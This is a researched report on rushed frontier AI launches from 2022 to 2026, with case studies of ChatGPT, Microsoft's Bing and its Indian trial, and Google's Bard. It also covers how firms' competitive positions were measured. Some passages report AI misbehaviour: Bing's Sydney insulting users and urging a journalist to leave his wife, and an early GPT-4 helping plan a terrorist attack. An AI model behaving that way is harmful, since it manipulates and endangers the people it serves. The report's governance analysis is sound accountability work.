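# Rushed frontier AI launches, 2022 to 2026, and the competitive position behind each

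## What counts as a rushed launch, and how a firm's position is judged

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that ranks among the most capable in the world when its developer releases it. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot in China. Most people use these models through chat services such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, which opened to the public in November 2022. Before a release, the developer tests the model for ordinary faults, such as false or abusive answers, and for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network.

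Reporters, outside testers and former employees have said many times since 2022 that a company cut testing short, or overruled the staff responsible for it, because a competitor was about to launch. The companies usually reply that they tested enough. These disputes raise a question about incentives, namely whether rushing comes from firms that are behind, level with their rivals, or in front. The answer affects what could reduce it. Rushing by firms that are behind should fade as they catch up or drop out, whereas rushing between equals should get worse as the gaps between firms narrow.

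### From training to release

Developers build a model in two phases. In pretraining, a neural network learns to predict enormous quantities of text, which usually takes months and gives the model most of its knowledge. In post-training, the developer adjusts the network with worked examples, human ratings and automated rewards until it follows instructions, reasons through problems and refuses certain requests. Engineers save intermediate versions, called checkpoints, and post-training may continue until shortly before launch, so the version that testers examine first often differs slightly from the one the public gets.

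Internal tests come first. Staff run sets of questions and simulated tasks, and "red-teamers" try to make the model misbehave. Much of the time goes into elicitation, which means finding the prompts, tools and extra training that bring out a model's best performance. Two days of casual prompting reveal little about what a determined user could get the model to do in a month. A company in a hurry can save time by making fewer attempts, or by scoring answers automatically instead of asking an expert.

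External testers (people or organisations outside the company) then get access to a near-final model. The testing window is the time between that handover and the public release. A company can shorten the window by handing the model over late, and it can reduce external testing by inviting fewer testers or none.

The next step is internal review, which at OpenAI is done by the Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders that recommends the safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out this process, along with the company's published rules on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. When OpenAI revised the framework in 2025, it explained that the group works from two internal reports, one on what the model can do and one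 on the safeguards. A company can rush this step by giving reviewers days instead of the usual weeks, or override it by launching against their advice. Because the framework lets leadership reject the group's recommendation, a launch against its advice need not break any rule.

In a system card, or model card, a developer reports its tests and the risks that remain. In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a typical recent example, OpenAI treated all three models in the family as "High capability" in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, found that none reached that level in AI self-improvement, and described the safeguards it had added in response. A company can save time by publishing its card late or including little detail.

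Companies often release a model in stages. With OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, selected organisations had the model first and paying ChatGPT users were to follow within days. A staged release can be a real precaution, because a small group of users may find faults before the wider release. It also lets a company claim a release date before the product is ready. Labels such as "experimental" and "preview" work in a similar way. In its list of model versions, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, dates Google's "experimental" Gemini 2.5 Pro to 25 March 2025 and the unlabelled version to 17 June, with several previews in between. Outsiders could therefore use the model for twelve weeks before the unlabelled version came out, and a developer that regards only that version as a proper release can delay its safety report for as long.

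### Four events that people confuse

A launch counts as rushed if there is evidence that the developer cut short, overruled or postponed testing, review or safety reporting to meet a date. Speed alone is not enough, because a company may move quickly when it has automated its tests or when the new model is a small update to one it already knows well.

Accusations of rushing tend to conflate four events with different consequences. A shortened testing window may let dangerous behaviour go unnoticed. Leadership overruling a review is arguably worse, because somebody noticed a problem and the company went ahead anyway. A late or missing safety report may not affect the testing itself, but it leaves outsiders unable to check it. Moving a launch date to meet a rival's is evidence of motive, but it makes a launch rushed only together with one of the other three events, since a company with a finished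 model can announce it a week early without shortening its tests. A developer may also shorten its tests to meet the date of its own conference or a promise to investors, without any pressure from a rival.

A short final test does not always mean weak testing. Suppose a company has decided to add safeguards once a model can complete half of a set of simulated cyberattacks. Testers spend six weeks with a checkpoint and, after trying hard, get it to complete 10 per cent. A month later, the final version gets two days of testing and completes 13 per cent. Two days are probably enough, since even a large error would leave the model far below the threshold, but they would be reckless if the checkpoint had reached 45 per cent.

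The argument holds only if the checkpoint was close to the final model. Late post-training can add a good deal of ability, so a version with most of its pretraining and two-thirds of its post-training may be a poor substitute for the final model. The companies had also made different commitments. In 2024 Anthropic's policy relied on a safety buffer between tests and did not require a test of the final model. OpenAI had committed to evaluating all its frontier models, and critics read that as covering the final version. The same hurried last week could therefore be consistent with Anthropic's commitments but hard to reconcile with OpenAI's.

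### Judging position at the date of the decision

We judge a firm's position as of the date it decided to launch, which may be weeks before the launch itself. We compare the best models each firm had already released by then, so the new model does not count towards its maker's position. If it did, a firm that was clearly behind and rushed out a model that took first place would appear to be a leader. If nobody has disclosed the decision date, we use the latest date by which the firm must have decided.

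A firm's model position is leading, tied or trailing. A firm was leading if its best model was ahead of its rivals' on most independent comparisons. It was tied if its best model was within measurement error of the best rival model, or if it made its decision in a period when first place changed hands every few months. It was trailing if its best model was clearly behind the leader's. Market position is a separate judgement, based on users, revenue and market share in the business the firm is defending or attacking.

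Three kinds of measurement help in judging model position. The oldest in wide use is Arena, long known as Chatbot Arena. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes it as an independent platform where millions of users rank models through blind comparisons. A user types a request, two unnamed models answer, and the user picks the better answer. Arena turns the votes into scores like chess ratings. If one model scores *d* points higher than another, it should win about 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of their decided contests.

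That formula converts the rating gaps in the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly statistical survey from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, into expected win rates. In early 2023 OpenAI's best model had 1,322 points and Google's had 1,117, a gap of 205, so users would prefer OpenAI's answer about three times in four. In the previous year's edition, roughly 97 points separated the first and fourth models, so the first would beat the fourth about 64% of the time. By March 2026 the best models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 25 points of one another, so the first would beat the fourth about 53% or 54% of the time, an advantage few users would notice.

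An earlier edition gave the convergence in percentages, which The Grid's *The Birth of a New Commodity Class*, a commercial page, repeats. In a single year the gap between first and second place fell from 4.9 to 0.7 per cent, and the gap between first and tenth fell from 11.9 to 5.4 per cent. The point gaps show the same trend and are the better guide, because the Arena scale has no natural zero and percentages of a score therefore mean little.

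Epoch AI takes a second approach. Its Capabilities Index pools results from more than 50 benchmarks, or standard tests, and infers each one's difficulty from the pattern of scores. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. OpenAI's GPT-4 held first place for 352 days from 14 March 2023. Seventeen models have led since then, up to June 2026, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks. Seven more weeks of testing would therefore have taken up a typical recent leader's entire time in first place.

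The third measure is the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that runs its own tests of commercial models. The version introduced in October 2026 gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied at 53 on the previous version. GPT-6 Astra scored 57 on the new one only because the tests had changed, so scores from different versions cannot be compared. In November 2026, Anthropic's newest model ranked first at 65, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put GPT-6.2 Astra five points above its predecessor, at 62.

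| Date | Measure | Highest | Compared with | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | Arena | OpenAI, 1,322 | Google, 1,117 | 205 |
| July 2023 | Epoch index | GPT-4, 125.8 | Claude 2, 119.4 | 6.4 |
| March 2026 | Arena | Anthropic, 1,503 | xAI, 1,495 | 8 |
| June 2026 | Epoch index | GPT-5.5 Pro, 161.3 | Claude Fable 5, 161.0 | 0.3 |
| September 2026 | Intelligence Index v4.3 | Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, 53 | Claude Opus 5, 51 | 2 |
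| November 2026 | Intelligence Index v5 | Claude Fable 5.2, 65 | GPT-6.2 Astra, 62 | 3 |

Different measures can put different companies ahead. In the summer of 2026, Epoch AI had GPT-5.5 Pro slightly ahead of Claude Fable 5, by far less than its margin of error, while Arena users ranked Fable 5 first for text, code and agent tasks on 7 July. Rankings can also differ within a single index. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports GPT-6 Astra ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the Epoch index, but behind it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. A company that sells mainly to programmers would have judged its position by the software engineering scores.

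All three measures have weaknesses. Stanford HAI cites research arguing that companies can adapt to Arena by trying out private variants on it, and Epoch AI concedes that developers can tune their models to particular benchmarks. Epoch also reconstructs its ranking by recalculating old scores as new results come in, and it counts any rise in the estimate, however small, as a change of leader. A high score doesn't guarantee good work either. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that neither of the two models at the top of the Epoch index met the standard that Epoch expects of its own employees. Judging a firm's position, though, only requires knowing roughly how it would have seemed to itself and its customers, and a rough consensus of public rankings is probably close to that.

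OpenAI was a clear leader for most of 2023, but from about 2025 on, most of the strongest firms count as tied most of the time. Tied firms would therefore account for many of the later rushed launches even if being tied had no effect on whether firms rushed, so a simple count of cases cannot show which competitive position makes a firm more likely to rush.

Google's case in early 2023 shows why a firm's model and its market position need separate judgements. Google handled the great majority of the world's web searches, so it led the market it was defending by a wide margin. Its public chat models were well behind OpenAI's, according to the Arena figures, although Stanford's series starts only in May 2023, after Google had announced its chatbot Bard. One could cite Google's conduct that winter as evidence either that laggards hurry or that leaders do. Recording the two positions separately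 makes it possible to see when a firm is protecting a market with a weaker model.

### Evidence, and what never reaches the record

Evidence that a company rushed falls into three grades. The strongest is the company's own admission or documents, such as an executive's statement, an internal memo, or the dates in a system card. The second is agreement among several independent sources, typically people with direct knowledge who spoke to a newspaper. Five outlets repeating one scoop count as one source. The weakest is inference from dates alone, as when two rivals launch on the same day and observers conclude that one of them changed its date. A single unnamed source also ranks near the bottom until someone confirms the account. Different parts of a case can have different grades, since a company may admit that testers had only a few days but deny that a competitor was the reason.

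Most of what the public knows about rushed launches comes from leaks, lawsuits and former employees, which reveal more about large firms that reporters watch closely. OpenAI has many former employees, prominent lawsuits and constant press coverage, so its lapses surface more readily than those of a smaller company or a Chinese developer whose staff seldom talk to Western newspapers. Published promises add to the imbalance, because outsiders can check a firm against its own detailed safety framework but have no such standard for a firm that promised nothing. Launches that went smoothly after a skipped test rarely become news.

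Later launches are also better documented. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its safety practices fit new legal requirements, including California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act. Such laws lead to documents that did not exist in 2023, and it is easier to establish that a report is missing when the law expects one. OpenAI's prominence among the cases, or a rise in their number after 2025, may therefore partly reflect better visibility.

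Each case ends with a case entry, a short record of the firm, the decision date, the firm's model position and market position, the trigger (the event that set the date), what the firm shortened, the strength of the evidence and the firm's reply. Any field may be "unknown", and the decision date often is.

The entries can be compared with three competing expectations, which formal models of technology races also explore. If trailing firms rush most, because they must catch up before customers settle elsewhere, rushed launches should come mainly from firms whose best model was clearly behind, and should become rarer as those firms draw level. If tied firms rush most, because a small gain or a few days decides the order, rushed launches should cluster in periods when first place keeps changing hands, and close to rivals' launch dates. If leaders rush most, because they have a lead to protect,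 rushed launches should come from firms still in front when a challenger's release is approaching.

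## ChatGPT and the new Bing, November 2022 to February 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Ten weeks later its main investor, Microsoft, added a chatbot running on a stronger OpenAI model to its search engine, Bing. Critics accused both companies of hurrying. OpenAI brought ChatGPT's release forward because it feared a rival, but it is hard to name a safety test that it dropped. Microsoft's more serious lapse seems to have happened in India, in a trial that began before ChatGPT's release.

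### Thirteen days in November

OpenAI had the chatbot for months before it decided to release it. *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023) reports that a team began building it in early 2022 to improve the company's language models. GPT-3, released in 2020, often failed to produce what users wanted. The team hoped to correct this with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn a higher reward. Conversation suited the method because people's replies would show when the model had done well. Beta testers did not like the chatbot much because they were unsure what to talk to it about. OpenAI switched to building expert chatbots for particular professions but lacked the data to train them. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described the eventual release as almost a "Hail Mary", a last attempt with little hope of success.

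By the autumn most of OpenAI was working towards GPT-4, a much more capable model. Roose (2023), in the New York Times column *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, cited three people with inside knowledge who said OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4 early in 2023, along with a few chatbots for trying it out. In mid-November, an executive told staff to release "Chat with GPT-3.5", free to everyone, in two weeks. Some employees were confused, because GPT-4 was nearly ready after months of testing. ChatGPT went live thirteen days after staff were told, which dates the instruction to about 17 November.

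According to Roose's sources, some executives worried that other companies would upstage OpenAI by releasing chatbots before GPT-4 came out. They also thought that quickly releasing an old model would bring in feedback for improving the new one. The column did not name a rival, but the journalist Karen Hao identified Anthropic, a company founded by former OpenAI employees, in her history of OpenAI, *Empire of AI* (2025). She wrote that executives had heard a rumour that Anthropic was about to launch a chatbot and were afraid of losing first place. The rumour was at best premature, as Anthropic did not release its first Claude model to the public until March 2023.

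An email that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, sent to the board on 1 October 2022 fits this account. He wanted to publish a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers, "before Stability or someone else does", referring to Stability AI, a company best known for image generators. He argued that this would discourage others from releasing models of similar power and make it harder for new efforts to raise money. The email became public through the spring 2026 trial of a lawsuit by Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs the competing company xAI, which alleges that OpenAI and Altman betrayed the organisation's charitable mission. The software developer Simon Willison noted the email on his blog. It concerned a different product, so it does not establish why ChatGPT came out when it did, but it shows that Altman was already considering an early release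 of older technology to hold back competitors.

OpenAI was also raising money at the time. Kahn noted that a cynic might connect the funding round with the launch date, and OpenAI replied that the timing was coincidental.

### What OpenAI cut and what it kept

OpenAI had only two weeks to prepare the product for the public, but much of the work was already done. The underlying model was an improved version of GPT-3, beta testers had used the chatbot, and software developers could already pay for access to closely related models. Roose describes no test that OpenAI cancelled. The launch mainly widened access, since anyone with a web browser could now try the technology for free.

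Wide public use still increased the risk. A model that gives false answers does more harm when millions of people ask it questions, and more people will look for ways around its restrictions, as users soon did successfully. Altman told users on Twitter that it would be a mistake to rely on ChatGPT for anything important. OpenAI had also given the chatbot more freedom on politics, sex and religion than it had given DALL-E 2, its image generator, whose safeguards some executives considered heavy-handed. Those executives had objected to the safeguards on principle, so hurry does not explain that choice.

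The decision arguably protected safety testing. OpenAI tested GPT-4 for about six months in all before releasing it in March 2023, and executives would have had to give up much of that testing if they had answered the rumour about Anthropic with GPT-4. They used a weaker, better-understood model instead. But ChatGPT's success put much more pressure on other companies, and Google declared an internal "code red" within weeks.

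Oversight inside the company was weaker than the testing. Willison (2023) quoted an article in The Atlantic reporting that many employees not directly involved, including some in safety roles, did not realise ChatGPT had launched. The few people who worked on it may have included safety staff, but the report suggests that OpenAI treated the release as a minor event. Employees bet on the number of users in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. ChatGPT passed a million in five days. Some staff had expected a chatbot based on a two-year-old model to bore people, and Meta's recent attempts gave them reason to, since its chatbot BlenderBot had flopped and it had taken down another system, Galactica, after three days.

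Tasha McCauley, an OpenAI director from 2018 to 2023, testified at the Musk trial that management had failed to inform the board of the decision to launch ChatGPT, according to Drecksler (2026), *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial*. Helen Toner, who sat on the same board, had said in 2024 that the directors learned of ChatGPT from Twitter. Unusually, a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI's business, and McCauley told the court that this arrangement depended on the leadership keeping directors informed, according to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site. Her complaint is about governance and would be just as serious if the chatbot had been tested for a year, and it is little evidence of whether testers lost any time.

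So ChatGPT does not clearly qualify as a rushed launch. The claim that fear of a rival influenced the launch date is well supported by insiders who spoke to two journalists. The evidence that OpenAI shortened its safety work is thin, and the strongest part of it concerns people the company did not inform.

### The trial in India

Microsoft had access to GPT-4 from the summer of 2022, well before almost anyone else outside OpenAI. Microsoft wrote in a statement of its safety policies that the two companies had jointly defined capability thresholds, and that a model reaching one of them would go to a joint Deployment Safety Board before its first release or any further deployment. The companies set up the board's processes in 2021, before any law required it, and Microsoft wrote that they had applied them to GPT-4. There were serious risks to review, since an early version of GPT-4 that OpenAI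 gave to outside testers would help plan a terrorist attack without objecting.

On 23 November 2022, a week before ChatGPT came out, a user named Deepa Gupta complained on Microsoft's support forum that a chatbot called Sydney had told him "you are irrelevant and doomed". Fortune (2023) could not confirm that Sydney's replies were authentic but found them similar to those that users of the new Bing received three months later. Microsoft confirmed that Sydney was a precursor of the new Bing. According to Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have known about Bing Chat's unhinged responses months ago*, the company ran tests in India and Indonesia sometime between November and January. Futurism dated the tests to shortly after ChatGPT's release, but Gupta had already posted his complaint by then, so ChatGPT's popularity cannot have prompted the Indian trial.

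The dispute is about which model Sydney used. In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, told The New York Times that some OpenAI employees believed the Indian version of Bing contained GPT-4. He had heard that Microsoft did not get the safety board's approval first. He said the board learned of the tests from reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing it more widely.

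Microsoft's spokesman Frank Shaw denied this, saying that the Indian tests had used neither GPT-4 nor any other OpenAI model, and that a predecessor of the safety board had reviewed and approved the first GPT-4 product in early 2023. The denial was plausible, because Microsoft had told The Verge in February 2023 that Sydney was an old codename for a chat feature based on earlier models, which it began testing in India in late 2020. A rude reply from Sydney therefore did not prove that GPT-4 had written it. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) pointed out that the claim about the Indian tests was Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the article and that Microsoft rejected it. That scepticism was fair on the evidence available then, which was one former employee's account of what colleagues had told him.

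Court testimony and a magazine investigation strengthened the accusation in 2026. According to Drecksler, Rosie Campbell, a former member of OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, which studied the risks of very advanced AI, testified at the Musk trial that Microsoft had deployed GPT-4 in India through Bing before the Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it. A month earlier, The New Yorker had published an investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz that focused on whether colleagues could trust him. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) described staff memos that alleged a series of deceptions.

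The investigation also covered the Indian trial. *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026), in the Indian newspaper Madhyamam, reports that OpenAI advised against the test and Microsoft went ahead without clearance. According to the article, McCauley heard about the test informally after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, said the episode was "kind of completely ignored". After publication, Microsoft confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India.

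If Microsoft did confirm it, Shaw's denial was wrong and the central fact is no longer in dispute. But Madhyamam is a second-hand source, and it reports both that OpenAI advised against the test and that Microsoft kept the test from OpenAI's leadership, which are hard to reconcile. Both could be true if the advice came from engineers below the leadership, but then Altman may have had nothing to tell the board at that meeting. The witnesses are also not fully independent of one another. Kokotajlo and Hilton belonged to the same group of critics in 2024, and they and Campbell may have heard the story from the same colleagues.

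Microsoft probably showed GPT-4 to ordinary users in India before the joint board had reviewed it. The reason is less clear. The Bing team may have seen a small trial as research rather than a release, although the companies' own rule covered any first release or downstream deployment. None of the witnesses suggests that a competitor's launch set the date.

### The new Bing and "Sydney"

Microsoft presented the new Bing on 7 February 2023 and opened it to a limited group of users. In June 2023 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft to move slowly in integrating GPT-4 with Bing, because the chatbot might give inaccurate and unpredictable answers, and that Microsoft went ahead regardless. Warren's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about Bing’s bizarre AI responses* summarised the report for The Verge, and International Business Times' *Microsoft ignored OpenAI's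 warning about launching unfinished Bing Chat service* relied on other outlets for the same story, so there is only one original source. OpenAI also stood to gain if Microsoft waited, because by February its own chatbot was competing with Bing for the same users.

The warning nevertheless proved accurate. Within days, users were posting conversations in which Bing insulted them, disputed plain facts or called itself Sydney. In the best-known one, a long exchange with Roose, the chatbot declared its love for him and urged him to leave his wife.

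Long conversations were the main problem. For each reply, the model takes the whole conversation so far as input and continues it in a way that seems to fit, with no fixed character to return to. When a user spends an hour asking about hidden desires, most of the input is about hidden desires, and the model's original instructions make up a shrinking share of it. Microsoft responded by limiting conversations to five turns, each a question and its answer, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India*. The limit did not change the model, but it ended most conversations before they could drift far.

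Microsoft could defend its testing by saying that a limited preview is itself a test, that few people had access, and that it imposed the limit about ten days after the launch. Its record also counted in its favour. Semafor, in an article on the early tests, acknowledged that Microsoft had long been a corporate leader in AI safety and ethics, but criticised it for not disclosing at first that it had tried the chatbot in India, or what it had learned there, when transparency was one of its own principles. That criticism is hard to answer. Complaints about Sydney's hostility had been on Microsoft's own forum for eleven weeks. Even if the Indian version ran on a different model, they were a reason to test how the new one behaved in long and unfriendly conversations.

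If Shaw was right, a joint body approved the GPT-4 version of Bing before February. Shaw spoke of a predecessor to the board, while Microsoft's policy statement dates the board's processes to 2021, but this may only mean that the body took its later name after the launch. The approval is compatible with OpenAI's warning, because the board's job was to look for major risks, such as help with weapons, and its members may not have regarded bad-tempered replies from a search assistant as their concern. On this reading, the February launch was reviewed, but it went ahead against the advice of OpenAI, which had built the model, and after an earlier trial in which the review had probably come too late.

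### How far the trial testimony reaches

The Musk trial produced the only sworn evidence on how OpenAI reviewed its early models, but little of it concerns these two launches. According to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers that the case was not about the safety risks of AI. The jury rejected Musk's suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). Its verdict was on Musk's claims against OpenAI, so it neither confirms nor refutes Campbell's statement about India.

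Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, said in a video deposition that Altman had told her the legal department had cleared a new model to bypass the safety board. Asked whether he had been telling the truth, she answered "no" (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). Musk's lawyer Steven Molo contended that OpenAI had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review in November 2023, and asked an expert witness to assume this. If Murati meant the same model, her testimony shows that the board was easy to bypass a year after the Indian trial, but it does not show how OpenAI handled ChatGPT or Bing.

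Toner told the court that making AI models is more like alchemy than chemistry, and that the safety board's methods had become "somewhat less slapdash" over time, in the words of The Verge's running coverage, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*. She evidently thought the earliest reviews were the loosest, so a sign-off on Bing in early 2023 may not have involved much examination.

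All of these witnesses had left OpenAI, some on bad terms. McCauley had voted to dismiss Altman, and Murati now heads a competing company. Witnesses are less likely to lie under oath, but they may still be repeating what colleagues told them rather than describing what they saw.

### Where the two firms stood

In November 2022, OpenAI was ahead of the other companies that had released a language model. Arena's ratings do not go back that far, but the earliest ones, from 2023, place it well ahead of Google, and Meta's two attempts had just failed in public. OpenAI's executives did not know how good Google's and Anthropic's unreleased models were. A firm that is ahead but does not know by how much has much the same reason to hurry as a firm that is level with its rival, because in either case a few weeks might decide who comes first. OpenAI's commercial position was much weaker than its technical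 one. Kahn obtained documents that projected revenue of less than $30 million for 2022 and a net loss of about $545 million. There was no established market for chatbots, so OpenAI had no customers to protect, but it badly needed investors to believe it was in the lead.

Microsoft used the strongest model in the world five weeks before OpenAI released that model under its own name, but it was far behind in search. Bing had about 3 per cent of the world market and Google more than 90. Google's search business took in $120 billion in the first nine months of 2022. At that rate, if revenue follows market share, each percentage point of the market was worth about $1.8 billion a year.

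These figures help explain why Microsoft was willing to launch a chatbot that it had reason to think was erratic. If the chatbot embarrassed the company, Microsoft could lose at most its already small share of the search market, and if it succeeded, gaining even a few points would justify the effort. Google risked more, because wrong answers could drive people away from a product that nearly everybody already used. Microsoft acted as a trailing firm would be expected to, although it trailed in search and not in AI.

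### Case entries

| | ChatGPT | The new Bing |
|---|---|---|
| Firm | OpenAI | Microsoft, with OpenAI's model |
| Decision date | About 17 November 2022 | Unknown; no later than 7 February 2023. The Indian trial was under way by 23 November 2022 |
| Model position | Leading among released models, but unable to see its rivals' unreleased ones | Leading, through OpenAI |
| Market position | No established market; small revenue and large losses | Trailing far behind Google in search |
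| Trigger | Fear that a rival, reportedly Anthropic, would release a chatbot first | A chance to take search users from Google; what fixed the day is unknown |
| What the firm shortened | Preparation time and notice to the board and staff; no known cut to testing | Probably the joint board's review before the Indian trial; it also went ahead in February against OpenAI's reported warning |
| Strength of evidence | Good for the trigger (insiders, through Roose and Hao); weak for any cut to safety work | Fairly strong for India (sworn testimony, and Microsoft's confirmation according to Madhyamam); one newspaper report for the warning |
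| Company's reply | The timing of the launch against its funding round was coincidental; it declined to comment on Roose's account | In 2024 it denied using any OpenAI model in India and said that a joint body had approved the 2023 release |

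## Google's Bard in 2023 and Gemini's image generator in 2024

ChatGPT threatened Google more than any other company, because people could ask a chatbot the questions they usually typed into Google's search engine. Google built a competitor, Bard, in about a hundred days and opened it to the public in March 2023, although two of its reviewers had recommended blocking the release. Reporters obtained internal slides, screenshots and a recording about Bard, so the evidence that it was rushed is much better than the evidence for ChatGPT. In February 2024 Google had to switch off part of Gemini, its new name for Bard, because it was drawing historical figures as people of the wrong race.

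### The code red

Google's researchers had already invented the transformer, the type of neural network that ChatGPT uses, and in 2020 the company announced a chatbot called Meena but did not release it. Google had judged Meena too risky, according to three people with knowledge of the process cited in Communications Today's *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, a reprint of an April 2023 New York Times article. Executives also feared that a chatbot could hurt the search advertising business and the company's reputation, according to Search Engine Land's *Why a Google search revolution never happened*, which summarised a Wall Street Journal report. By late 2022 only a few outsiders could use LaMDA, a newer system.

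Three weeks after ChatGPT's release, Grant and Metz (2022) reported in *A New Chat Bot Is a ‘Code Red’ for Google’s Search Business* that Google's management had declared a "code red". One executive described the effort as make or break for the company's future. Advertising had supplied more than 80 per cent of Google's revenue the year before, and a chatbot's one-paragraph reply leaves little room for the adverts that accompany a list of links.

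Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, took nine days to overturn the company's plans, according to The New York Times' *Inside the A.I. Arms Race That Changed Silicon Valley Forever* (2023). On a Friday, which was 9 December 2022 if the nine days are counted from ChatGPT's release, Google's top lawyer, Kent Walker, told his staff to redo slides they had spent weeks preparing for the Advanced Technology Review Council, a group of executives who discussed the safety of new products. Jen Gennai, who directed Google's Responsible Innovation team, attended the council's meeting. In a recording quoted by Communications Today, she recalled Walker telling the executives that AI was the company priority and adding "Let's get in line". Some of them replied that they would maintain safety standards.

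Google put Sissie Hsiao, a vice-president, in charge of building a rival to ChatGPT and gave her 100 days, according to a 2025 history of the project in WIRED by Paresh Dave and Arielle Pardes. Counted from 9 December 2022, the 100 days ended on 19 March 2023, two days before Bard opened. Google had so set the deadline before anyone could know how well the product would work, and reviewers had only the time the engineers left them.

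### Shorter reviews and lower scores

Before the code red, Gennai's team of about a dozen people could spend months testing an AI system for bias and other faults, independently of the engineers who built it. Dave and Pardes reported that Google shortened this testing for Bard, and that engineers produced new versions faster than the reviewers could examine them.

The old process also had weaknesses. Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a reprint of a Bloomberg investigation, cited two employees who said that ethics reviews of products were almost entirely voluntary, apart from some categories such as biometrics and products sold through Google's cloud business. In Fox Business' *Former Google employee*, a former employee said that staff submitted cases through an online form with no deadlines, and that many reviewers had no background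 in AI. Part of the delay therefore came from poor organisation, which Google could have fixed without making anything less safe.

In January 2023, The New York Times obtained a slide presentation outlining Google's plans, which it described in an article that Khaleej Times carried. Google had created a "Green Lane", a fast-track procedure that pushed fairness and ethics reviewers to approve products sooner. It also planned to find ways for development teams to review their own work and to "recalibrate" how much risk it accepted. Google prioritized factual accuracy and safety for a planned demonstration of search with chatbot features. For other products, it set a lower bar of limiting hateful or false output without necessarily preventing it.

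Gennai explained the change to her team in December. Google scored each product's readiness in several categories, and engineers still had to reach 100 per cent in some, such as child safety. But a product would no longer need 99 per cent for fairness, Google's term for reducing bias. According to Insurance Journal, she said "we might be at 80, 85 percent, or something" and that this would be enough for a launch. If the score is the share of test questions that a product handles acceptably, the permitted failures rose from 1 in 100 to between 15 and 20 in 100.

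Gennai said that compromises might be necessary to speed up releases, not that 99 per cent had been the wrong standard for fairness, so the lower score is evidence of hurry. Different thresholds could still be justified, because a biased answer usually does less damage than material that endangers a child, and a chatbot that had to be almost perfect in every category might never be released.

### An announcement ahead of the tests

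Pichai (2023), in *An important next step on our AI journey*, announced Bard on Monday 6 February. Selected outsiders, whom he called trusted testers, would get it first, and the public would follow "in the coming weeks". Google probably chose the date in response to Microsoft, which presented its new Bing the next day, though this is inferred from the dates. 9to5Google's *Following Google’s Bard reveal, Microsoft confirms February 7 event* noted that Microsoft had sent out invitations the week before, so Google could easily have known about the event. But Microsoft may also have been pre-empting Google, which had an AI event on 8 February, according to BGR's *Microsoft Announces Surprise Event For Tomorrow, One Day Before Google's AI Event* (2023). Pichai had also told investors the week before the Bard announcement that a release would come "very soon", according to Bove (2023), in *The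 A.I. wars heat up as Google makes a major play*.

In an example in the announcement, Bard described discoveries by the James Webb Space Telescope for a nine-year-old. Bard's answer wrongly credited the telescope with the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system, which a European telescope in Chile took in 2004. Coulter and Bensinger reported in *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad* (Reuters, 8 February) that shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, had fallen by as much as 9 per cent, cutting its value by $100 billion.

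Anyone checking the advertisement could have found the mistake in a few minutes, so it suggests rushed publicity more than a gap in safety testing. The fall in the share price did not clearly give Google a reason to slow down. Reuters also attributed the fall to a disappointing company event and investors' fear that Google was losing ground to Microsoft, and that fear was a reason to go faster.

Google asked its whole staff to test Bard only after announcing it. In mid-February, according to CMSWire, Pichai asked employees to spend two to four hours each looking for its faults. By launch, 80,000 employees had taken part and Google had invited 10,000 trusted testers, according to his memo of 21 March, which Newsio (2023) reproduced from CNBC. If each of the 80,000 gave the time he asked for, they spent between 160,000 and 320,000 hours in total. A dozen reviewers working full time for three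 months would work about 6,000 hours.

On hours alone, Bard was among the most heavily tested chatbots of its time. Thousands of staff typing whatever occurs to them will find many kinds of bad answers, and Google improved Bard by asking them to rewrite those answers. But specialist reviewers look for rarer and more serious harm, compare what they find with a standard, and recommend whether the company should launch, which the staff test did not include. The trusted testers had 43 days, compared with the roughly six months OpenAI had spent on GPT-4.

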